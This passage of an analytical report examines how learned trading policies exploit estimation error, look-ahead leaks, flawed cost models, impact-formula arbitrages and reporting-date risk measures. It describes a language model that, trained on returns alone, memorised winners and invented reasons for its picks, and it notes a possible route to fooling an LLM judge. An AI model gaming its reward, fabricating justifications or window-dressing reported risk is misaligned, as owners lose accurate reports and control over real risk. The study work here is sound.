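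The error grows with the number of assets the policy can choose from. Suppose every asset has a true ES of 10, and the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimate then averages 7.7 among five assets, 6.9 among ten, 5.0 among 100 and 3.5 among 1,000. This bias arises without any tampering, because each estimate is unbiased until the policy selects the lowest. When the assets' true risks differ, a low estimate partly reflects lower risk, but the chosen asset still tends to be riskier than its estimate suggests.

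### Arbitrages that exist only in the record

A policy that can combine assets has far more portfolios to choose from. In the 2000s, the physicist Imre Kondor and several co-authors worked out how much damage this wider choice can do. *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures* reported the surprising result that in some samples the lowest achievable ES was minus infinity.

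An example with two assets and two days shows why. Asset 1 returns 1% on Monday and −2% on Tuesday, while asset 2 returns 2% and −1%, so asset 2 does better on both days. A policy with capital of 100 could borrow and sell 10,000 of asset 1 and buy 10,100 of asset 2. On this record it gains 102 on Monday and 99 on Tuesday. Its worst day is a gain of 99, and a larger trade would look even safer. If asset 1 then gains 1% on Wednesday while asset 2 stays flat, the policy loses all its capital.

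Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that for every coherent measure, the measured risk has no minimum if one portfolio never does worse than another on any day in the record and does better on at least one. The proof uses the same step as the theorem on ρ-arbitrage, repeatedly adding the difference between the two portfolios so that the measured risk keeps falling. But here the arbitrage exists only in the record, and the next record may reverse it. *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (2014) calls this a "false arbitrage alert" and notes that VaR has the same instability when calculated from a fitted distribution.

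For the worst-case measure, the probability that a minimum exists has an exact formula. With N assets, T observations and T ≥ N, it is

p(N, T) = (1/2^(T−1)) × Σ C(T−1, k), summed from k = N−1 to T−1,

where C(T−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T−1. This equals the chance of at least N−1 heads in T−1 tosses of a fair coin. It holds for the elliptical family of distributions, which includes the normal. The table gives 1 − p, the probability that a false arbitrage appears.

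| Observations per asset | 10 assets | 100 assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% |
| 2.5 | 8% | 0.05% |

With very many assets, the change becomes a sharp threshold at N/T = 0.5, or two observations per asset. Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard calculated the threshold for ES with normally distributed returns in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*. The threshold is 0.4945 at the 80% level and very close to 0.5 at 90% and above. At lower levels it falls towards zero, because ES then averages over more ordinary days and a lucky asset can more easily turn that average into a gain.

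Staying below the threshold prevents infinite positions but not large errors. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) calculates the error for independent, normally distributed assets of equal risk, where the best portfolio holds the same amount of each. As N/T approaches the threshold, the measured ES of the optimised portfolio falls to zero while its true ES grows without limit.

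Variance can't become negative, but it has a milder form of the same problem. By a standard result for many normally distributed assets, with N assets and T observations, the optimised portfolio's measured standard deviation is √(1 − N/T) times the lowest one achievable, and its true standard deviation is 1/√(1 − N/T) times the lowest. With 100 assets and 200 observations, the measured figure is 71% of the minimum and the true figure is 141%. *Regularizing Portfolio Optimization* (2009) lists several other measures whose errors also grow without limit, each at its own threshold of N/T.

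Caccioli and colleagues conclude that keeping the error in ES to around 5% would take more data than any institution could realistically have. Heavy-tailed returns made the estimates worse in their simulations. Fitting a normal distribution to the returns, instead of using the raw record, helped less than they had hoped, even though the returns in that test were normally distributed.

A ban on short selling keeps the positions finite, but Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out that the optimiser then buys as much of the lucky asset as the rules allow, and switches to a different one in the next sample. A policy at its position limits, as the hedging policies with the borrowing cap probably were, may be responding to a real opportunity or to a chance pattern in the data.

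These calculations cover fixed portfolios, not learned policies. A neural network that changes its positions with the market can form many more combinations than N fixed weights can, so it probably needs more data. A simulator can supply as many paths as the designer wants, which removes sampling error but not the simulator's own errors, such as a wrong drift.

### Four losses out of 2,000

ES uses fewer observations at higher confidence levels. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) trained policies on batches of 2,000 simulated outcomes. At the 99.8% level, only four of these lie in the tail. Each training step therefore adjusts the policy to suit four outcomes, which change with every batch.

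Extreme-value theory makes use of more of the data. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Davar and colleagues estimate both from all the losses beyond u and then calculate

ES ≈ u + [σ/(1 − ξ)] × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where s is the fraction of losses beyond u divided by 1 − a, and a is the ES level. The formula applies for ξ between 0 and 1. Suppose 5% of the 2,000 losses exceed a threshold of 10, so that the estimate rests on 100 losses instead of four. At the 99.8% level, s is 25. With σ = 4 and ξ = 0.25, the ES is about 41.7. With ξ = 0.5 it would be 82, so a great deal depends on the shape.

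Davar and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on a bank that had sold a 26-week call option. The policy had one parameter, the fraction of the option's gamma (the sensitivity of its delta to the share price) to offset with expensive options. A search over a million simulated paths put the best fraction at about 0.60 for ES at the 99.9% level. In 100 training runs, the extreme-value method came closer to this than ordinary averaging did, especially with batches of 1,000 paths, where only about one loss lies in the tail. Neither method settled on the best fraction, because both estimates are biased in small samples. The extreme-value method works only for policies with few parameters, which excludes neural networks.

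*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds a Pareto tail into the neural network that predicts a policy's future rewards. The tests used simulated robots, not trading. In one test, a running robot had a 5% chance of a large penalty at each step above a speed limit. Policies trained with the Pareto tail broke the limit in 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three other methods, and collected nearly as much reward as the best of those.

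Both methods assume that moderately large losses carry information about extreme ones. Seller has no moderate losses, so if the record doesn't include its crash, the Pareto distribution has nothing to extrapolate from. A policy trained on an extreme-value estimate might even learn to replace many moderate losses with a rare enormous one, as position A does.

### From the fitted market to the real one

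Recent work puts a bound on what an owner can lose by training a policy in a fitted market and using it in the real one. Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that maximise expected utility minus a penalty for ES. Write J for a policy's score in the real market and Ĵ for its score in the fitted one. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than e, and let π* be the policy that is truly best. If the optimiser returns a policy π̂ whose fitted score is within η of the highest possible, then

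J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] ≤ e + η + e.

The last bracketed term is how much the simulator overrates the chosen policy, like the gap between 7 and 10 in the five-asset example.

Gelissen and Yuan split e into error from using the wrong kind of model and error from imprecise parameters. They show that the ES penalty multiplies errors in the return model by a factor proportional to 1/(a(1 − a)), where a is the ES level. This expression is about 21 at the 95% level and 101 at 99%, so raising the level to catch rarer losses makes the policy's score more sensitive to errors in the simulator.

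The bound is far too loose for an owner to estimate how much is at stake. With the seven assets in Gelissen and Yuan's experiment, the parameter term contains 8⁷ × ε^(1/13), where ε is the largest parameter error. This falls below 1 only when ε is below about 10⁻⁸². They also do not quantify the errors from simulation and optimisation. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) develops statistical tests of ES forecasts that allow for estimation error when there are many variables. A forecast can pass such a test on average and still be too low for the positions a policy selects.

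### A language model trained on market returns

Luck in the returns can mislead training even without a risk measure. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters to pick Chinese shares from daily news. Its reward r was the chosen portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the index return and trading costs. The training data ran from July 2024 to June 2025. They tested the model on the following four months in China and, without further training, in the United States.

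They also trained versions whose reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Another language model judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the news supported the reasoning, how well the decision followed from the reasoning, and how well the news supported the decision. The fixed reward is r + 2s, where s is the average of these three scores. The dynamic reward is r × (0.5 + s) for a gain and r × (2 − s) for a loss. The table shows averages over five runs.

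| | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32.6% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.9% |
| Market return only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.6% |
| Fixed reward | 39.4% | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.4% |
| Dynamic reward | 37.8% | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.3% |

Training on returns alone halved the reasoning score and multiplied the hallucination rate by twelve. The return in China still rose by 5 percentage points, about as much as under the dynamic reward. In the United States, every trained version earned less than the untrained model. The dynamic version beat the returns-only version there by 2.7 percentage points, but its returns had a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs.

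Sun and colleagues conclude that the market-only model memorised shares that had done well during training and invented reasons for buying them. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. A direct test would change the news and check whether the model still picked the same shares.

They call the behaviour reward hacking. Whether fitting noise counts as reward hacking depends on the proxy and the true objective. Suppose the proxy is the average return in the training year, and the true objective is the average over all the ways the market might have gone. A policy that exploits the luck of that year can raise the proxy and lower the true objective, so the two form a hackable pair. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also requires the policy to do worse than the base policy. If the base policy is the untrained model, the market-only version did better than it in China and worse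 in the United States, although the untrained model's US returns varied by about 4 points between runs.

On this evidence, an owner who cared only about Chinese returns has little reason to complain, but one who wanted decisions grounded in the news does, because the reward ignored the reasoning and the quality of the reasoning collapsed. This decline in reasoning is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, and more market data would not necessarily fix it. Any problem that more data would fix is better called overfitting.

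Sun and colleagues also tried an alternative reward that simply multiplied the return by the reasoning score, which created a new loophole. A trade that loses 4 then receives −4 with perfect reasoning and 0 with worthless reasoning, so worse reasoning raises the reward whenever the trade loses. Under this reward, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. They interpret the gap as evasion of the penalty. But the model writes its reasoning before the return is known, so it could evade the penalty deliberately only on trades it had some reason to expect to lose. Bad reasoning may also have led to worse trades. Under the dynamic reward, the score on losing trades was 0.966.

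The dynamic reward has its own bias, which gives a policy with good reasoning an incentive to choose volatile shares. When the reasoning is perfect, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged. A share that is equally likely to gain or lose 10% then earns an average reward of 2.5, although its average return is zero. In China, the largest fall from a peak was 12.0% under the dynamic reward, compared with 10.9% for the market-only version. But it was also 12.0% under the fixed reward, which lacks this bias, so the larger fall may have another cause.

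The high reasoning scores also warrant some caution because the judge's scores were part of the reward. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step because their computing budget was limited, and they leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge.

### News from after the close

A backtest can also contain information that no trader had at the time. Developers often match news to prices by calendar date. A headline published at 16:05 then appears next to that day's 16:00 closing price, so a simulated trader can use the headline to buy at a price set before it came out.

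Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news or a raised outlook and bets against it after bad news. On data from 2026, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at the close. It lost 0.067% per trade when the test used actual publication times and traded at the next opening price. Most of the difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 1.03% per trade when matched by date and lost 0.083% when matched by time.

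Wang then showed the early headlines to trading agents based on two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Over 18 pairs of runs, the agents with early news returned 1.4 percentage points less than those without it, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4.4 to +1.9. Their orders were still filled at the next opening price, which already reflected the news. Even when measured from the close, their decisions on shares with after-close news beat the market by only 0.53% over five days, a difference that was not statistically significant.

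These agents did not profit from the loophole, but nobody had trained them on the backtest. A policy trained on data matched by date, with trades at the closing price, would earn a reward each time it used future information. The 0.32% per trade is a better guide to that policy's incentive to exploit the loophole than these agents' results are.

Wang's benchmark tests for leaks of this kind by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and checking that nothing the agent saw up to that day has changed. The test caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions. It missed 12 when the days were at fixed points in the period, because the agents decided only every fifth day.

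A language model's training data can also include the price moves it is later asked to forecast. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without being given any data, how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25. Showing the model real company names did not improve its forecasts, however, so the memory did not help in this case.

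Even with a clean backtest, a developer can choose an agent that was only lucky. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. If returns across seeds are normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of ten agents that differ only in their seed would then beat the group's average by about 7 points, and a developer who kept that one would have a better record without having improved the agent.

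## Trading costs that the cost model leaves out

A backtest replays the same prices whatever the policy does, so the market's reaction to the policy's orders appears only in the cost model. If the cost model charges too little for some kind of order, training pushes the policy towards it, and some cost formulas even pay the policy for trading.

### What an order costs

Buyers of a share pay the ask price, and sellers receive the slightly lower bid price. The gap is the spread, and anyone who trades immediately loses about half of it compared with the midpoint. A large order also uses up the shares on offer at the best price, so the rest of it trades at worse prices. Part of this price impact is temporary and disappears as new offers arrive, but part is permanent because other traders take the order as information about what the share is worth.

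*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) turned this division into formulas that many cost models still use. Suppose a trader sells a block of shares in steps of length τ, selling nₖ shares in step k and holding xₖ afterwards. The market price S and the price S̃ that the trader receives are

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + σ√τ ξₖ − τ g(nₖ/τ) and S̃ₖ = Sₖ₋₁ − h(nₖ/τ),

where σ is the volatility, ξₖ is random noise, g is the permanent impact and h the temporary impact. The expected cost of the whole sale is

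E = Σ τ xₖ g(nₖ/τ) + Σ nₖ h(nₖ/τ).

Permanent impact reduces the value of every share the trader still holds, while temporary impact affects only the shares sold in the current step. In the simplest version, both impacts are proportional to the speed of trading, so the cost grows with the square of the order size.

Measured impact grows more slowly than that. According to the square-root law, an order of Q shares moves the price by about

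I = c × σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is the daily volatility, V is the average daily volume and c is a constant. Q counts the whole order, including all the pieces into which the trader splits it. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) tests the law on every liquid share on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, using nearly eight years of data that link orders to individual traders. The average exponent was 0.489. The same method gave 0.489 on simulated prices that followed an exact square root, so the small difference from 0.5 probably comes from the method. The constant c averaged 0.842.

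*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) also found that, for Apple shares, a square root fits much better than a straight line. It estimated c at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, but Vasaikar had to guess from anonymous data which trades belonged to the same order. An older study of 29,509 Citigroup orders, *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005), rejected the square root for temporary impact in favor of a power of 3/5. The studies disagree about the exact curve, but in all of them impact grows less than proportionally with order size.

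An owner can't easily check a cost model against a few real trades. The Citigroup orders cost 0.04% on average, but costs for the middle half ranged from −0.11% to 0.19%, because prices also moved for reasons unrelated to the orders while traders were filling them.

### One order at two sizes

Many backtests charge a flat fee of 10 basis points (0.10% of the value traded). To show what this leaves out, this example uses a $100 share with a daily volatility of 2%, a volume of one million shares a day, a half-spread of 5 basis points and the Tokyo average for c. If the price rises along the square-root curve as the order fills, the buyer pays, on average, two-thirds of the final impact.

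| | 1,000 shares | 100,000 shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the order | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Share of daily volume | 0.1% | 10% |
| Half-spread | 5.0 basis points | 5.0 basis points |
| Average impact | 3.6 basis points | 35.5 basis points |
| Estimated cost | $86 | $40,500 |
| Flat fee | $100 | $10,000 |

The flat fee slightly overcharges the small order and covers only a quarter of the cost of the large one. The fee matches the cost for an order of about 0.2% of daily volume. The size of the error depends on c, but the fee is too low for the large order at every value considered here. That order costs 19 basis points with Vasaikar's corrected value of 0.34, and 68 with 1.5, the average that Sato and Kanazawa found when they fitted each trader separately.

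Suppose the policy can predict a price rise of 30 basis points. Buying and later selling costs 20 basis points in flat fees, which leaves a profit of 10 basis points whatever the order size, so training pushes the policy to trade as much as possible. With 100,000 shares, the simulator records a profit of $10,000. If the impact of the purchase has faded by the time the policy sells, the estimated true result is a loss of about $51,000. The true profit is highest when the order is around 0.35% of daily volume, and the trade loses money above 0.8%. Increasing the order beyond 0.35% raises the proxy and lowers the true return, as in a hackable pair.

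Replacing the flat fee with a square-root formula can let a policy understate its costs in a different way, by splitting orders. Under the formula, the total impact cost of an order of size Q is proportional to Q^1.5. If the simulator treats each piece of an order as a new order, splitting it into N equal pieces divides the charge by √N, so a policy can avoid 90% of the impact cost by trading in 100 pieces. To prevent this, the simulator has to include the impact of earlier pieces when it prices later ones.

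A linear formula underestimates the market impact of small orders. If it matches the square-root law at 10% of daily volume, it gives the 1,000-share order an impact of only 0.36 basis points instead of 3.6. A policy trained with this formula would be penalized too little for frequent small trades.

### Five algorithms and two cost models

In March 2026, Abbade and Costa tested how much the cost model changes what policies learn. They trained five standard reinforcement learning algorithms, known as A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3, to trade the shares in the NASDAQ-100 index. One version of each policy paid a flat fee of 10 basis points. The other paid

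cost = |x|P × [ε + (α/2 + β) × σ|x|/V]

for trading x shares at price P, where ε is a half-spread of 5 basis points by default, α sets the permanent impact and β the temporary impact. The permanent part also shifts the price for later trades, and half of that shift fades every five days by default. In this formula impact is proportional to order size, so it is the straight-line version, not the square-root law.

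The main experiment allowed only long positions and used the differential Sharpe reward. In a second task, the policy chose portfolio weights. Abbade and Costa ran each algorithm with both default and tuned training settings. The table gives some of the total returns on the test data.

| | Flat fee | Impact model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share trading, TD3, untuned | 22% | 18% |
| Share trading, TD3, tuned | 24% | 30% |
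| Share trading, PPO, tuned | 34% | 25% |
| Portfolio weights, TD3 | 26% | 32% |
| Portfolio weights, PPO | 31% | 28% |

The cost model had its largest effect on the untuned TD3 policy. Under the flat fee, the policy traded 19% of its portfolio each day, at a daily cost of $200,000. Under the impact model, it traded 1% a day, at a daily cost of $8,000. Nearly all of the saving came from trading less, because the cost per dollar traded was similar under both models. At the flat fee of 10 basis points, $200,000 pays for $200 million of trades, which implies a portfolio of about $1 billion. A cost of $8,000 on 1% of that portfolio is roughly 8 basis points.

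The flat-fee policy traded heavily and earned 22% instead of 18%, but this doesn't show that the flat fee is the better cost model, because the 22% was calculated after deducting only the flat fee. The share-trading comparison consisted of 20 backtests, one for each combination of algorithm, cost model and tuning, and the simulator charged each policy under the cost model it had trained on. Testing whether the flat-fee policy had exploited a cost model that charged too little would require keeping its trades and recalculating their costs with the impact model.

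The reported figures allow a rough version of that test. The flat-fee policy's average order was 1% of a share's daily volume. With the volatility, spread and c used above, the square-root formula gives a cost of about 16 basis points for such an order. The test period lasted about 19 months, judging by the total return of 32% and annual return of 19.35% reported for one of the policies. Trading 19% of the portfolio a day for that long, at 6 basis points more than the simulator charged, would have cost nearly 5% of the portfolio, enough to erase the policy's lead of four percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed volatility and on treating every order as average.

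The tuned policies are harder to interpret. PPO's return fell from 34% to 25% under the impact model, but its volatility also fell from 19% to 15%, so its Sharpe ratio barely changed (from 1.06 to 1.03). TD3's return rose from 24% to 30%. Savings on trading can't explain that rise, because at a turnover of 4% a day the flat fee takes only about 1.6% of the portfolio over the whole test. The policy must have learned to hold different shares, either because the impact model improved training or by luck, and one backtest for each combination isn't enough to tell which.

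Tuning may also have inflated these returns. Abbade and Costa reserved 2025 for the final test and tuned on earlier data, but a 19-month test ending in January 2026 would have begun in mid-2024, so it may have included data used for tuning. All the tuned share-trading policies beat the 19% return of an equal-weighted index fund. In a third task, which allowed borrowing and short selling and used no tuning, every policy did worse than that fund. In that task, the impact model raised DDPG's Sharpe ratio from −2.1 to 0.3 and lowered SAC's from −0.5 to −1.2.

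### Orders that grow during training

Charging for impact didn't stop policies from trading more as training continued. With the impact model and untuned settings, PPO's average order rose from 1% to 2.4% of daily volume, and its daily turnover from 2.2% to 7.9%. Abbade and Costa conclude that tuning is essential for restraining this tendency. Tuning made the orders much smaller, but they still grew from 0.25% to 0.65% of daily volume, a slightly larger proportional increase than without tuning.

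A policy whose orders grow during training may be exploiting the cost model, but it may also have learned to predict prices, which should make it trade more. Or it may have memorised the training prices, so that large trades look profitable only on the training data. Returns on new data help distinguish these cases. In the portfolio-weight task, the tuned TD3 policy traded more as training went on, and its test returns improved. PPO's test results in the same task peaked at the tenth pass through the data and then got worse, while the orders of its untuned version kept growing.

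### Cost models that pay the trader

Xia and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit quirks of its backtester or cost model. In the most extreme case, the modeled cost becomes negative, and a policy that cannot predict prices can profit from the price impact of its own trades.

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Huberman and Stanzl worked out which price impact formulas let a trader expect to profit from a round trip, a series of purchases and sales that add up to zero. They call such a round trip a price manipulation, and later papers use the term *dynamic arbitrage* for the same opportunity. They proved that if impact doesn't change over time, the permanent part must be proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise a trader can expect unlimited profit with an unlimited Sharpe ratio. The temporary part doesn't have to be proportional.

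*Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) describes a continuous-time result that Jim Gatheral published in 2010. If permanent impact is proportional to the speed of trading, no round trip makes money on average. If it isn't, and there are no temporary costs, some round trip does. For example, when impact grows less than proportionally with speed, a trader can profit by buying slowly and then selling quickly, because the slow buying raises the price more per share than the fast selling lowers it.

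Three trades are enough to check a formula. Suppose a purchase of v units raises the market price permanently by f(v), and the buyer pays the price from before the trade plus a temporary cost of κv per unit. Sales work the same way in reverse. The policy buys x, buys x again and sells 2x:

| Trade | Price per unit, relative to the start |
| --- | --- |
| Buy x | κx |
| Buy x | f(x) + κx |
| Sell 2x | 2f(x) − 2κx |

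The expected profit is 3x f(x) − 6κx². Suppose the temporary coefficient κ is three times the permanent coefficient θ. If impact is linear, with f(x) = θx, the profit is −15θx², which is a loss at every size. If impact is strongly concave, with f(x) = θx^0.1, the profit is θ(3x^1.1 − 18x²), which is positive for every size x below about 0.137 and peaks at about 0.073θ.

Linear permanent impact does not always rule out profitable round trips. If f(v) = θv and the simulator fills orders at the price from before the trade, the expected profit of any round trip is (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared trades, which is positive whenever κ is below θ/2. The α/2 in Abbade and Costa's formula removes this profit by charging each order for half of its own permanent impact.

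A policy can also exploit price impact that varies over time, which Palmari, Lillo and Eisler (2024) study in *Optimal execution in a time-varying environment*. Suppose a policy buys x units when the permanent impact coefficient is θ₁ and sells them when it is θ₂, paying half of its own impact each time. Before temporary costs, it gains (θ₁ − θ₂)x²/2, so it profits by buying when the market is thin and selling when the market is deep. A simulator that updates its impact coefficients with volume and volatility can allow this profit unless its temporary costs are high enough to cancel it.

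How market impact decays also matters. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) cites a result that non-linear impact allows dynamic arbitrage if the decay curve is finite at time zero, as it is for exponential decay. A designer who replaces linear impact with the more realistic square root but keeps exponential decay may therefore make round trips profitable in a simulator that was previously safe. A large enough spread could still make them unprofitable.

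Square-root impact can be modeled without creating an arbitrage. In Guéant's model, the impact of a trade depends on how much the trader has already bought. The first purchase of x raises the price by √x, and the second only by √(2x) − √x. Selling 2x moves the price back down the same curve, so the gains and losses cancel and only the temporary costs remain. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) also avoids arbitrage, using a different model. It warns that profitable round trips in an impact model would make portfolio algorithms unstable.

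All these results concern round trips, so they don't rule out false profits in a simulator that lets a policy end an episode still holding shares. Suppose a policy owns 1,000 shares and buys 100 more, with θ = 0.001 and κ = 0.003. It pays 0.30 per share above the old price, while the market price rises by 0.10. The policy loses 20 on the new shares but gains 100 on paper on the old ones. A reward based on the portfolio's value therefore rises by 80, even though impact is linear. Making the policy sell everything before the episode ends removes the paper profit.

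### A policy trained where manipulation pays

In July 2026, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*) used DDPG to train policies in a simulator with a known dynamic arbitrage. The simulator used the concave formula above, with an exponent of 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. Each policy observed only the time, its position and the price. Episodes had 21 steps. The policy could buy or sell in the first 20, and the last step closed its position.

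After 500 training episodes, they tested the policy on 1,000 new ones and compared it with a numerical optimiser that knew the true formula and with optimisers that knew its form but had to estimate θ, κ and the exponent from simulated orders. The table gives average profits in units of 0.0001.

| Volatility | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0168 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| p-value for the learned policy | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
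| Optimiser, true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Optimiser, estimates from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimiser, estimates from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |

The learned policy made a statistically significant profit at the low and middle volatilities but not at the high one. The arbitrage still exists at high volatility, because a fixed series of trades has the same expected profit at any volatility, but noise makes that profit harder to detect. The policy's profits there had a standard deviation of 0.0434, so confirming an average profit of 0.0005 would take about 30,000 test episodes.

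Every loss in the bottom row is more than 20 times as large as the biggest gain in the table. These optimisers had the right kind of formula but poor estimates of its parameters, and they traded heavily on arbitrages that did not exist. A policy trained in a faulty simulator faces the same danger in a real market. Under the simulator's formula, equal purchases in the first 20 steps followed by one sale earn at most about 0.00051 on average. With linear impact and the same coefficients, the same trades lose about 0.00052.

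### Does the reward explain the result?

The learned policy bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. Its average profit of 0.0005 is close to the best possible for equal purchases, so it appears to have found the arbitrage. But the reward printed in the paper casts doubt on how it did so. That reward is

r = Sv − κv²,

where v is positive for a purchase. A purchase costs money, so its cash flow should begin with −Sv. The printed formula counts it as income.

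Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this reward favours buying at every step. When they changed the first term to −Sv, the policy learned to sell first and buy back at the end. The reward, rather than anything the policy had discovered about the market, therefore determined whether it bought or sold first. In this simulator, swapping a strategy's buys and sells leaves its profit unchanged, so the wrong sign need not reduce the profit. But the steady buying alone is not evidence that the policy had learned to manipulate the price.

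The closing sale does not fully cancel the false income because the training used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the weight of the last step to 82% of the first. Without discounting, the sale would cancel the false income, and the printed reward would penalise manipulation because the trading gain would enter with the wrong sign. If the price is 1, a scale that fits the volatility figures, the remaining false income for the best strategy of equal purchases is about 0.13, roughly 250 times the profit from manipulation. Correcting the sign without removing the discount creates a similar incentive to sell first.

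Something other than the printed reward must have kept the policy's trades so small, perhaps a different formula in the code or a rescaled price. At a price of 1, the purchase that maximises the reward in a single step is about 1,667 units, and the policy was allowed up to 15. Buying 15 units in every step would lose about 28 on average. To make a profit with equal purchases, the policy has to buy less than 0.14 units at a time.

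The experiment shows that a learned policy can end up with trades that profit from a faulty impact formula, but it is weaker evidence that maximising profit led the policy to those trades. A clearer test would use the exact cash flow as the reward, with no discounting, and repeat the training with linear impact, where these coefficients allow no profitable round trip. If the policy still bought for 20 steps under linear impact, the arbitrage could not be the reason.

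The arbitrage is also fragile. Raising the exponent from 0.1 to 0.5, with the same coefficients, cuts the best profit from equal purchases to about a fiftieth. The simulator also has no spread. At a price of 1, a half-spread of about 3 basis points would make this pattern unprofitable at any size, and Abbade and Costa charge 5 basis points by default.

A designer can look for such loopholes before training a policy. Tsaknaki and colleagues ran an optimiser from 500 random starting points to search for profitable round trips, using only the cost formula and no price predictions. If any round trip has a positive expected profit, a policy can make money in the simulator just by trading. The search has to use the simulator's actual time steps, fill prices and decay, because a formula that is safe in continuous time can fail when the code divides time into steps.

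If the simulator also contains artificial traders who react to prices, the designer has to search for loopholes in the whole simulated market, because searching the formula alone would miss those that depend on the traders' reactions. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm learned to push the price up and then sell to simulated trend followers.

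## Cutting risk only on reporting dates

Firms calculate many risk and performance figures only on certain dates, such as the last day of a quarter. A policy can improve such a figure by cutting its positions shortly before the date and rebuilding them afterwards. This is called window dressing. It works regardless of what the policy has earned so far, unlike raising a Sharpe ratio by changing leverage after good or bad results.

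### One measured day out of sixty

Suppose a policy trades for a 60-day quarter. Each unit of exposure earns 0.01 a day on average, and selling a unit and buying it back costs 0.04. At the end of the quarter, the owner charges the policy 0.20 per unit of measured exposure to account for the risk.

If the owner measures exposure only on day 60, dropping a unit for that day saves the 0.20 charge. Dropping the unit costs 0.04 in trading and 0.01 in lost earnings, so the policy gains 0.15. If the owner instead averages exposure over all 60 days, dropping a unit for one day saves only 0.20/60, or 0.0033, and still costs 0.05. The result is the same on average if the owner measures exposure on one secret, randomly chosen day, because the policy has a 1 in 60 chance of saving 0.20.

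The table applies this to a policy that holds 100 units and can sell at most 80 in a day.

| | Hold 100 throughout | Hold 100 for 59 days, then 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| Trading costs | 0 | 3.2 |
| Exposure on day 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Average exposure | 100 | 98.7 |
| Result if the charge uses day 60 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| Result if the charge uses the average | 40.0 | 36.3 |

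The window-dressing policy has a reported exposure of 20, although its average exposure was 98.7. If the owner cares equally about risk on every day, the bottom row is the true objective and the row above it is the proxy. Switching from steady holding to window dressing raises the proxy from 40 to 52 and lowers the true result from 40 to 36.3, so the proxy and the true objective form a hackable pair. If steady holding is the base policy, the switch is also reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

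The owner could not have found the fault by watching the base policy. If that policy changes its exposure between quarters but keeps it steady within each one, exposure on day 60 always equals the quarter's average. The proxy then agrees perfectly with the true objective until the policy learns to exploit the difference during training.

More generally, let the measure be a weighted average of daily exposures, with weights wₜ that sum to 1. Write c for the charge per unit, k for the cost of a round trip and g for the daily earnings. Dropping a unit for d consecutive days pays when

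c × (sum of wₜ over those days) > k + d × g.

When one known day carries all the weight, dropping the unit for that day is worthwhile if c > k + g, which holds here because 0.20 > 0.05. With equal weights over T days, dropping it for d days is worthwhile if d × (c/T − g) > k. Here c/T is 0.0033 and g is 0.01, so the condition fails for any d. If the owner raised the charge to 0.90, c/T would be 0.015 and the policy would do best to drop the unit for the whole quarter. That would be a real reduction in risk, as the charge is meant to produce.

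The condition also shows which positions a policy would window-dress. A unit that costs more than 0.19 to sell and buy back isn't worth dropping even for the only measured day, so the policy would cut the positions that are cheap to trade.

### What a policy needs to know

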